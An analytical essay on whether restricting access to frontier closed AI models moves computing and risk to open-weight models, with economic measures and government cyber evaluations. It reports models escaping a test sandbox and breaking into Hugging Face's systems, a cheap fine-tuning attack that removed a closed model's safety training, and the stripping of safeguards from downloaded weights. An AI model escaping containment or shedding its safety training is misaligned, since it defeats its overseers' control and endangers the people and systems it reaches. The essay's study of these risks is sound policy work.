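# Do open-weight AI models move computing or risk elsewhere when frontier access is restricted?

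## Open weights, restricted access and sandboxes

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's parameters stay on machines that the developer controls, and everyone else sends requests to a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. The best-known open-weight models come from Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai.

During 2026, access to some of the strongest closed models narrowed. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of an article in TIME, names GPT-Rosalind and Claude Mythos among the models whose developers restrict access because of concerns about cybersecurity and biological research. Governments can also impose restrictions. Some people who are denied access may download an open-weight model instead. Their computing would then move to other machines, and any risk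 in their work may move with it, possibly to places where nobody is monitoring it. It is unclear how often this happens, or whether offering supervised or vetted access would change it.

### Weights and what it takes to run them

A modern AI model is a large network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit acts on the next. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights using examples, and the final weights largely determine what the model does. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) say in *Beyond the Binary* that debates about openness focus on the weights for this reason, since anyone who has them can reuse and alter the model without repeating the training. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,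 a review that over 100 experts helped to prepare. Developers often call models with published weights "open source", but most keep back the training data and much of the code, so an outsider can run and change the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

Running a trained model, which is called inference, requires enough fast memory to hold all the weights at once, and this is the main obstacle for large models. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates the requirements for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The weights take up 405 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, or 810 at the model's original precision of two bytes. An Nvidia H100, the standard data-centre chip of the time, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000. The one-byte version needs at least eight of these chips and the two-byte version eleven, or twelve to process very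 long documents. The chips would therefore cost between $200,000 and $300,000, not including servers, electricity and staff.

Those prices date from early 2025, and the cost of running a large model in one's own building has since fallen sharply. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them at each step, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). The model needs about a terabyte of memory, which four Apple desktop computers can supply for roughly $38,000, by the estimate in Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026). This figure is not strictly comparable with the earlier prices, because desktops that can load a model may not serve a whole office at a useful speed.

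People who can accept a weaker model have cheaper options. Quantization shrinks a model's file by storing each weight less precisely. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Solaiman and colleagues note that a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer. Both techniques can reduce performance.

A user of open weights also doesn't need to own any hardware. She can rent machines from a cloud company and install the model there, or pay a firm that has already installed it. Mint lists seven platforms that offer Muse Spark Open this way, including Groq and Together AI. Such a service looks much like a closed one to the customer, and the provider can keep logs and cut off users. However, the customer can switch to another host or run the weights on her own hardware. The term "open-weight" therefore describes who may have the model but doesn't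 specify where the computing happens, which matters for any claim that release moves computing from one place to another.

### From internal use to free download

A developer has several options between keeping a model secret and making it public. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy" and reproduces researcher Irene Solaiman's gradient of access.

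Under the most restricted form of access, only the developer's own staff use the model. The next is vetted access, which gives approved users abilities that the developer withholds from the public. A public service lets anyone with an account send requests through a website or an API, an interface that lets other software call the model. Some services also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further on their own examples. More open forms of access let people outside the developer download the weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) uses the term "gated access" for releases in which identified people may download some components, including the weights. An open-weight release lets anyone download the weights, and a fully open release adds the training data and the code.

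Vetted access is the step most relevant to the question of switching, and OpenAI runs a large scheme of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company opened the scheme to security workers in February 2026 and in April set out to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants prove their identity, partly through an automated check. Approved applicants get existing models that refuse security questions less often. Users in the highest tiers, who must give stronger evidence that they defend systems for a living, can get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to help with tasks such as working out what a compiled program does without its source code. OpenAI first offered this version to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers.

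Like this scheme, a download gate checks who is requesting access. The two differ once an approved person has downloaded the weights, because the developer is then in much the same position towards that copy as if it had published them. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore places the critical boundary at the point where weights become publicly available and treats finer distinctions on either side as secondary.

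### What a developer gives up

The developer of a hosted model gets most of its control from the fact that every request passes through its machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes open release for the most capable systems, lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke accounts, update safeguards, and discontinue the model. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) adds automatic filters on users' inputs and the model's outputs. A host that learns of a flaw can also fix it once for all users.

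Withdrawal is the most drastic of these powers, and a government can trigger it as well as the developer. In June 2026, a US directive led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes from this that an administrative order can cut off users' access to a hosted frontier model at any time and without notice.

None of this works on a downloaded copy. The new holder can strip out the safety training, combine the model with others, connect it to tools that act on the internet and pass the result on, all without the developer's knowledge. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer can no longer trace a harmful use back to its source, and that users can remove any label marking text or images as machine-made. However, they expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among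 well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning those models takes substantial computing and skill.

Some weaker controls remain after release. Websites that distribute models can take one down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, though not for a motivated one who can find a copy elsewhere. A licence can forbid certain uses, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce such terms, and cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited. The developer also decides whether to release another model. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports analysts' warning that countries treating Chinese open releases as insurance against American pressure are exposed if Beijing changes its policy. They would keep the copies they have but fall behind.

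Hosting a model does not guarantee that its safeguards stay intact either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, using ten hostile training examples and spending less than $0.20. The host of a closed model can shut down such a service or ban the customer, but there is no equivalent remedy against someone fine-tuning a downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

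Users who run an open model themselves gain control that the developer gives up, which makes it harder to explain why people choose open models. Solaiman and colleagues say the advantages of local hosting include keeping sensitive data private, using a model that does not change without warning, and not depending on an outside company for access. A hospital or a bank might choose an open model for these reasons without ever having been refused by a closed one. A rise in open-model downloads after a closed model becomes harder to get therefore does not by itself show how many people the restriction drove away.

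### Three meanings of "sandbox"

Writers on AI use the word "sandbox" for three different things, and a statement that is true of one can be nonsense about another.

The kind of sandbox that matters most to users is a setting where approved people work with a model under monitoring. Gomes gives the example of "monitored cloud environments paired with subsidized access", which he expects to keep more activity where auditors can see it, although he favours open weights with safeguards built into the computing hardware. Such a sandbox overlaps with vetted access, but it controls where people use an ability and who can observe them, as well as who may use it. OpenAI's scheme has a little of both, since the company warns that customers who want it to keep no record of their requests may face limits on the more permissive models. Because this kind of sandbox gives users a working model, it can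 compete with open weights for the same people. Whether they choose it will depend on how good the model is, how long approval takes and how much they mind being watched.

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, a regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which a national authority lets a company develop and test an AI system for a limited time, under official supervision and according to an agreed plan. The authority provides guidance but doesn't give the company access to a new model, so any effect on the choice between open and closed models is indirect. A firm that can settle its legal doubts about a closed service in a sandbox might stay with that service instead of running an open model itself. A sandbox could just as well encourage the use of open models, since the product under test may be built on open weights.

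An execution sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program runs with little or no access to outside storage, memory or networks. It is meant to contain software, not to give anyone access, and it can fail. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing models in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out through an unknown flaw in a software-package server and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open models. Headlines about a model escaping its sandbox refer to this kind of sandbox, so they are not evidence about whether supervised access can keep researchers from turning to open models.

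### One refusal, four choices

Suppose a security researcher finds a suspicious program on a client's server, gives part of it to a closed model and asks what the code does. The service refuses because her request looks just like one from somebody writing such a program. She can apply for vetted access and wait for approval, apply to a sandbox if there is one for work like hers, download an open model and ask that instead, or give up.

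If she waits, the computing happens later on the same company's servers, linked to her name. If she uses a sandbox, it happens on machines whose operator can see what she does. If she downloads a model, it happens on her own or rented hardware, and the company that turned her away sees none of it. If she gives up, no computing happens and the client's problem stays unsolved.

Suppose she downloads the open model. The effect of its release depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have waited, the release moved work that was going to happen anyway. If she would have given up, it made new work possible, which is welcome unless the user is the person who wrote the malicious program. If she had always planned to keep her client's files in the building, the refusal did not move her work.

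Something similar happened after the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with models behind commercial APIs. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. Forlini later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers, so none of the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, left the company's systems. The team finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

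The episode is good evidence that users do switch models after a refusal and can do so quickly, but poor evidence of how common this is. Hugging Face's business includes distributing open models, and it already had the machines and staff to run one. It was also investigating an intruder, so it could hardly wait for an application to be approved. It advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an incident. Arranging a vetted account in advance might also have prevented the refusals, but the data would then have gone to an outside company.

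A developer cannot take back weights once it has published them. If its likely users are people whom closed services have refused, it needs to know beforehand who they are and what they would do without the weights. Those who restrict access risk losing sight of users without stopping them. Gomes argues that restriction without a supervised alternative may displace risk rather than reduce it. In the wider policy dispute of 2026, the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the current approach "excessive and likely counterproductive". If few people switch to open-weight models, however, restriction mostly works as intended, and the case for building a sandbox depends on the value of the work that refused users would otherwise abandon.

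## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Gomes writes that when access is restricted and users have no supervised alternative, activity "migrates from partially auditable environments to ones where oversight is minimal". Many people in the debate make some version of this claim. It sounds plausible but is too vague to test, because two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it is true.

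### What the claim leaves open

The claim doesn't specify whose activity moves. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that developers in Jakarta, São Paulo and Nairobi won't wait for Washington to settle its access policies and will use whatever is available. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* quotes a music start-up founder who had come to rely on Anthropic's Fable 5. The US order of June 2026 told Anthropic to block non-Americans from that model, so a developer in Nairobi was a direct target. American firms lost access only because Anthropic found screening users too complex and took the model offline for everyone.

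Whether a cheaper model can replace a frontier one also depends on the task. Lindy, which makes AI assistants for email and calendars, moved all its traffic to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 in June, according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. The head of Comment.io, which is building a document editor for programmers and AI agents, told NPR that a cheaper model wasn't worth it if his team then spent weeks fixing its mistakes.

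"Restriction" can mean many things. Anthropic withdrew a model completely, while OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for GPT-5.6. A usage cap is milder. In July, Anthropic's subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 before paying extra (Willison, 2026). Gomes often means limits on open-weight models themselves. Such limits might send people to foreign providers, but that wouldn't show what users do when they lose a closed model.

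This ambiguity affects his evidence. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The smugglers were evading controls on hardware, and an employee who uses a forbidden chatbot may well be using a closed one. The examples show that people get around rules, but not that anyone moves from a closed model to an open one.

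Finally, the claim needs a counterfactual, or what would have happened otherwise. Testing whether restriction moves activity means comparing the actual world with one where the same open models exist but the closed model stays available. Testing whether open-weight release moves activity means comparing the actual world with one where the restriction stands but the developer never published the weights. The two effects can differ greatly, and comparing current figures with last month's doesn't measure either one.

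### Four links in the chain

The claim that release moves computing or risk combines four smaller claims:

1. Capability: an open-weight model can do the task well enough.
2. Switching: people who lose the closed model use the open one instead.
3. Computing: the work moves to different machines, under different oversight.
4. Harm: the damage that people do with AI moves, grows or shrinks as a result.

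Evidence that an open-weight model is capable of harm doesn't show that attackers will use it. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) points out that the open Kimi 2.5 was competitive with closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. He concludes that trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle. This may be right, but he offers little evidence on how many attackers have switched to open models or would switch. In his main case, an attacker used closed, hosted models and met very little resistance from their safeguards, so the harm didn't depend on anyone moving to open weights.

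In 2025, capable open models were available, but most use stayed with closed ones. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. Open models typically caught up with the best closed ones within three to six months, and closed models cost six times as much on average. Yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens, the fragments of text in which providers measure use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, similarly found that open models were about 90% cheaper at equal measured intelligence but never reached 30% of use. Nagle and Yue suggest that switching costs, trust in a brand or aversion to foreign models may explain why use stayed with closed models, but they can't separate these causes.

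Those figures are now out of date. American models' share of OpenRouter's traffic fell from roughly 70% to 30% in the year to August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and most of the Chinese models that replaced them are open. A claim about switching therefore needs a date as well as a population. OpenRouter also accounts for just under 1% of the market, by Nagle and Yue's estimate, and its customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy.

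Some users may be unable to switch to an open model even if it scores well on benchmarks. Solaiman and colleagues note that many researchers may lack the hardware to run a large one.

Users can also switch without their computing moving very far. NPR reports that many American companies use Chinese open models through hosting firms to keep their data in the United States. Demirer and colleagues found that more than 20 hosts served some open models. Such a host may be subject to the same courts as Anthropic, so whether the move means "less oversight" depends on what the host records and whether anyone reviews it.

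Lastly, computing can move even when no harmful use moves with it. For example, when Hugging Face switched to an open model to investigate an attack, the closed providers could no longer see the investigation. If the attacker had made the same switch, the risk might have grown. Even then, only the marginal risk would be attributable to the model's release, meaning the risk beyond what closed models and existing technology already made possible.

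The effect can shrink quickly along the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users lose access to a closed model for 100 tasks. An open model can do 80 of them, users switch for half of those, and 30% of the switched tasks run where nobody monitors them. Then 12 of the 100 tasks end up unmonitored. A few of those 12 could still pose more risk than the other 88, because the users most willing to switch and run their own hardware may be the ones with the most to hide. Gomes expects people who want to evade oversight to keep moving even when a supervised alternative exists.

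### Relocation and growth

Relocation means that a given amount of computing or risk moves elsewhere. Growth means that the total increases because people do things they would not otherwise have done. Suppose users do 50 tasks a week with a newly released open model. If they would have done 30 of these with a closed model and not done the other 20 at all, the release has relocated 30 tasks and added 20.

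Whether work done on an open model counts as relocation or growth depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer in Nairobi used a closed model in May, lost access in June and downloaded an open one in July. Her work has relocated if the baseline is May, but it is growth if the baseline is a July in which she had neither model, because she would have done none of it. Both descriptions are correct, so people who use different baselines can appear to disagree even when they agree on the facts.

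The limited evidence on new models suggests that they both replace existing use and add new use. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined use on OpenRouter around three releases early that year. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, while use of rivals such as DeepSeek and GPT-4o showed no obvious change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, its use rose quickly and none of the comparison models lost traffic at the same time. Fradkin reads the Anthropic case as substitution within one family of models and the Google case as an expansion of the market. These were closed models released under no new restriction, so the results show that total use can grow, but not how much it would grow if access were restricted.

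He also says that this kind of before-and-after comparison assumes that nothing else that could affect demand to a similar degree happens at the same time, and that the release doesn't draw people to the platform or away from it. If a new open model brought developers to OpenRouter who had previously bought directly from Anthropic, the data would not include their earlier use, so their move would look like growth.

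Companies can also add a model without dropping one. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a supplier they already had. It concludes that firms rarely replace one AI company with another and instead add more. But firms may make little use of what they add. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using several models rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but that in most of these firms a single model still accounted for more than 90% of use. A count of firms that have tried an open model would therefore greatly overstate how much work has moved.

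### The diversion ratio

Economists have a standard measure for where customers go when a product becomes unavailable. The diversion ratio is the share of the restricted product's lost use that goes to a particular alternative. For a product that disappears completely, *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data* (2025), a study of how people choose books, gives a formula that it credits to Conlon and Mortimer. Applied to a closed model c and an open model o, it is:

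$$D_{c \to o} = \frac{s_o^{(-c)} - s_o}{s_c}$$

Here s_c and s_o are the shares of all tasks that the closed and open models handle while both are available, and s_o^(-c) is the open model's share once the closed model is no longer available.

Suppose users have 100 tasks. The closed model handles 40, the open model 20 and other closed services 30, and people do the last 10 without AI or not at all. After the closed model is withdrawn, the open model handles 30 tasks and the other closed services 48, leaving 22 that people do without AI or not at all. The diversion ratio to the open model is (30 − 20) ÷ 40, or 0.25. Other closed services gain 45% of the lost use, and the remaining 30% no longer involves AI.

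Restriction can also work through price. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) defines the ratio for a very small price rise, as the use the alternative gains divided by the use the more expensive product loses. This ratio can differ from the one for a withdrawal, because a small price rise drives away the customers who cared least about the product, while a withdrawal also removes those who would have paid almost anything for it. Evidence about users who left Fable 5 to save money is therefore a poor guide to what its most dependent users do when it is withdrawn.

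Leaving out the people who give up can badly distort the result. Economists call this group the outside option, and *Demand Estimation for Rationally Inattentive Consumers* (2026) shows how large it can be. In a standard model of demand for 20 tuna products, on average about 94% of a product's lost sales went outside those 20, to other tuna or to no tuna at all. In a second model that accounted for shoppers' limited attention, the figure was 139%, because the other 19 products lost sales too.

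A negative diversion ratio is possible for AI models, as it is for tuna. DoorDash's technology chief says the company gives "lower-level work" to the open model Kimi, according to Fortune (2026). If a firm used a closed model to plan its projects and an open one for the routine steps, losing the closed model might reduce its use of both.

### Why two trends moving together are not enough

The events of June 2026 look like a natural test. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the order that took it offline came three days later. On 16 June Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, an open model that came close to the best closed models on several benchmarks. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), on the website yage.ai, used OpenRouter's data to examine who had gained from the ban. Between the second and fourth weeks of June, Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7%. It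 concluded that GLM had taken most of the share Anthropic lost.

The data don't support this. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens, a loss of about 0.3 trillion. GLM gained about 1.8 trillion a week, even after subtracting the roughly 63 billion tokens a day that the same analysis counts for the older GLM-5.1, so most of its gain can't have come from Anthropic's measured loss. Anthropic might have grown with the market had the order never come. If it had kept its earlier share of the larger total, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens. Measured against that figure, its loss is about 1 trillion, more than three times as large, but still too small to explain all of GLM's gain.

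The timing also suggests that the release of GLM-5.2, rather than the order, triggered the surge. Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 had not yet appeared only on the three days from 13 to 15 June. GLM-5.1's traffic stayed below its usual level on all three, including the Monday. It jumped to 231 billion tokens on the day Z.ai announced the new model, and the two versions together reached 600 billion the day after. But the order may have left many developers looking for a replacement, and GLM-5.1 may not have been good enough, in which case the surge depended on both events. Three days, two of them at a weekend, are too few to tell which explanation is right.

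Price could have produced the same pattern. A million output tokens cost $50 from Fable 5 and $4.40 from GLM-5.2, according to Fortune's July figures. Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of American firms' tokens on OpenRouter every week since 8 February, four months before the order (Quartz, 2026). Dawn's headline credits the "US crackdown" with the surge in open models, but the article's main statistic is a fall in the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI from 55% to 33% between January and June. The crackdown can't have caused a shift that was well under way by February.

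Fortune's August commentary makes the opposite causal claim, that American companies are choosing Chinese models for price and performance and nobody is forcing them. The long trend fits this explanation better, but both can be true. One founder told Dawn that the episode was a "powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative. He may have switched later, for a lower price, after learning that a government could remove his first choice overnight. A restriction can also affect people who were never denied access, and its effects can continue after it is lifted.

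The choice of unit can create or hide a trend. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 uses about 42,000 tokens on a task for which GPT-5.5 needs 16,000. If a user moved one such task from GPT-5.5 to GLM-5.2, OpenRouter's data would show GLM gaining more than two and a half times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 lost. The shift looks much smaller when measured in customers. Fortune (2026) reported that among businesses that spend money on AI through Ramp, a corporate spending platform, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July. During one week of that July, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens American firms used on OpenRouter. These figures cover different customers and use different units, so they don't contradict each other, but quoting only one could make the shift look trivial or overwhelming.

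### When the effect of release depends on access

The claim is often that releasing open-weight models moves more activity elsewhere when users have no supervised way to get a frontier model. Gomes bases his case for monitored, subsidised cloud access on this version of the claim, but he doesn't measure the effect.

Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction effect, the amount by which one measure's effect changes when another is in place. The following figures are invented and give the number of unmonitored tasks per 100 users.

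| | Without the open-weight release | With the release | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Restriction | 10 | 45 | 35 |
| Restriction with a sandbox | 8 | 30 | 22 |

The release adds 15 tasks outside monitoring without a restriction and 35 with one. The interaction effect is the difference, 20 tasks. Calculating it from the restriction's effect gives the same result, since the restriction adds 5 tasks without the release and 25 with it. If the release and the restriction had acted independently, they would have added 15 and 5 tasks to the original 5, for a total of 25 outside monitoring instead of 45.

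When the authorities add a sandbox to the restriction, the release adds 22 tasks, 13 fewer than under the restriction alone. Unmonitored work after the release falls by 15 tasks, from 45 to 30, but 2 of those would have come back under monitoring even without the release. Comparing only the post-release totals would therefore overstate the sandbox's reduction of the release's effect as 15 tasks. In this example, the sandbox doesn't fully undo the restriction, because the release still adds 7 more tasks than it would if the closed model were freely available.

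The size of the interaction depends on whether one counts tasks or multiples. The release multiplies unmonitored work by 4 without a restriction, by 4.5 with one and by 3.75 with a sandbox. Because these multiples are fairly close, someone who reports them could say that access makes little difference to the effect of release, while someone who counts tasks could say that it more than doubles that effect. The count is the better measure for a regulator who cares how much work goes unmonitored, but anyone making the claim has to specify which measure they are using.

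The table also shows why data from June 2026 can't establish an interaction. Before 16 June, OpenRouter's data cover a few days with Fable 5 available and a few days without it. After that date, they cover two weeks when Fable 5 was restricted and GLM-5.2 was out. At no point in June was GLM-5.2 out while Fable 5 was freely available, and by the time Fable 5 returned in early July, Anthropic had capped its use and was changing its billing. A study would have to find or create that missing combination. Even a complete table would only count work outside monitoring, without showing how much of it had relocated, how much was new, or whether any of it did harm.

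### What a well-formed claim must name

The examples below describe one possible claim, about security analysts who lose access to a closed model.

| The claim must name | For example |
|---|---|
| The people | Security analysts at small firms outside the United States |
| The task and the standard | Working out what a malicious program does, accurately enough to act on |
| The restriction and its date | Complete withdrawal of one named closed model from a given day |
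| The open model and how people get it | One named model, which analysts download or rent from a host |
| Where the computing starts and ends | From the developer's logged servers to the analysts' own machines, which nobody monitors |
| The unit and the period | Tasks per 100 analysts per month, as a count and not a percentage change |
| The counterfactual | The same analysts in the same month under the same restriction, but without the open release |
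| Relocation or growth | How many of the tasks analysts would otherwise have done elsewhere, and how many not at all |
| The harm | Leaks of client data, and attacks that existing tools would not have made possible |
| The supervised access on offer | None, compared with a sandbox that approves analysts within a week |
| What would count against it | The release adds no more unmonitored tasks without a sandbox than with one |

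## Checking whether an open model can replace a restricted one

Someone who loses access to a closed model can replace it with an open one only if the open model does their task well enough at a cost they can afford. Most of the detailed evidence concerns cybersecurity, because fear of hacking motivated many of the 2026 restrictions and two government laboratories have repeatedly tested how well open models can hack.

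### How far behind open models are

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models.

AISI set the models 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as breaking encryption or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which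 was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps in sequence, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

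From these results, AISI estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the larger gap on the network as weaker evidence. It also couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

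In the same month, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, shortly before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. Later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so a model that stops at step 17 has probably done less than half of the work.

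Estimates differ on how far GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, lags in cybersecurity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, put it about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that it matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

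Counting back from August, NIST's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of April, and Barry's puts it level with those of January or February. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview between those dates. Epoch AI placed that model about seven months ahead of the trend on benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model builds exploits (working attacks that use a flaw). The two estimates therefore differ on whether an open model had caught up with Mythos Preview.

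Anthropic's tests support the shorter estimate of the lag. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on one benchmark, and Mythos Preview in 56. But Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, and one benchmark isn't enough to establish how long the lag is.

Epoch AI finds that the best open models have lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability; its earlier estimate was three months. CAISI's tests show longer lags. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. CAISI (2026) had earlier placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

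| Open model | Evaluator | What the evaluator measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short security tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short security tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Attack on a simulated network | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | About 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST, in The Straits Times | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
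| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

The lag for one model can vary by three months depending on the test, as much as the whole improvement AISI reports since 2025. Part of the variation comes from how evaluators calculate the lag. They typically pick a score and count the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open one. By this method, *How far behind are open models?* finds 4.3 months between OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. It also warns that the first model to pass a given score has often been a little lucky. Evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances of an early lucky pass, which may make the lag look longer than it is.

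### Why a lag doesn't measure substitution

Even if a user knew exactly how far open models lag behind restricted ones, she wouldn't know whether she could switch. Most tasks have a threshold below which a model's work is useless, so an open model that falls just short of it can't replace the restricted one for that task.

CAISI's private benchmark, PortBench, asks a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language and counts how many hidden tests the new version passes. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Suppose a firm has found that a rewritten tool is worth repairing only if it passes at least 55% of the tests, and that otherwise its programmers should start again. If every job scored the model's average, Opus 4.8's rewrites would be worth repairing but GLM-5.2's would not, so a firm that lost Opus 4.8 would move none of that work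 to GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.2 scores more than two-thirds as high. If the firm could accept 40%, GLM-5.2 would fully replace either closed model.

A real firm has many jobs with different thresholds. Let F(q) be the share of its jobs for which a model of quality q is good enough. The share of a closed model's jobs that an open model could take over is then:

$$R = \frac{F(q_{\text{open}})}{F(q_{\text{closed}})}$$

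Suppose GLM-5.2 is good enough for 60 of a firm's 100 jobs and Opus 4.8 for 75. R is 60 ÷ 75, or 80%. At a firm with harder work, GLM-5.2 might be good enough for 10 jobs and Opus 4.8 for 50, so R would be 20%, even though the models and the lag between them are the same. R also sets an upper limit on the diversion ratio, since a firm can't move a job to a model that can't do it. The limit is lower for a firm that already gives its easy jobs to the open model, because the jobs left with the closed model are the hard ones.

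In December 2026, AISI found a sharp difference between closed models on Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Zero Energy has stronger protection than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had not yet tested other companies' models on the network, so nobody knows whether the best open models can break in.

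A benchmark score that includes partial credit can hide a model's failure to complete the task. ExploitBench, which Anthropic later used to test GLM-5.3, presents 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and a model earns points for each stage of an exploit. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the highest stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the leading closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 might have been a reasonable substitute for someone who needed only to show that a flaw crashes the browser, but not for someone who needed a complete attack. GLM-5.3 managed some complete attacks a few weeks later.

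### Cost, hardware and skill

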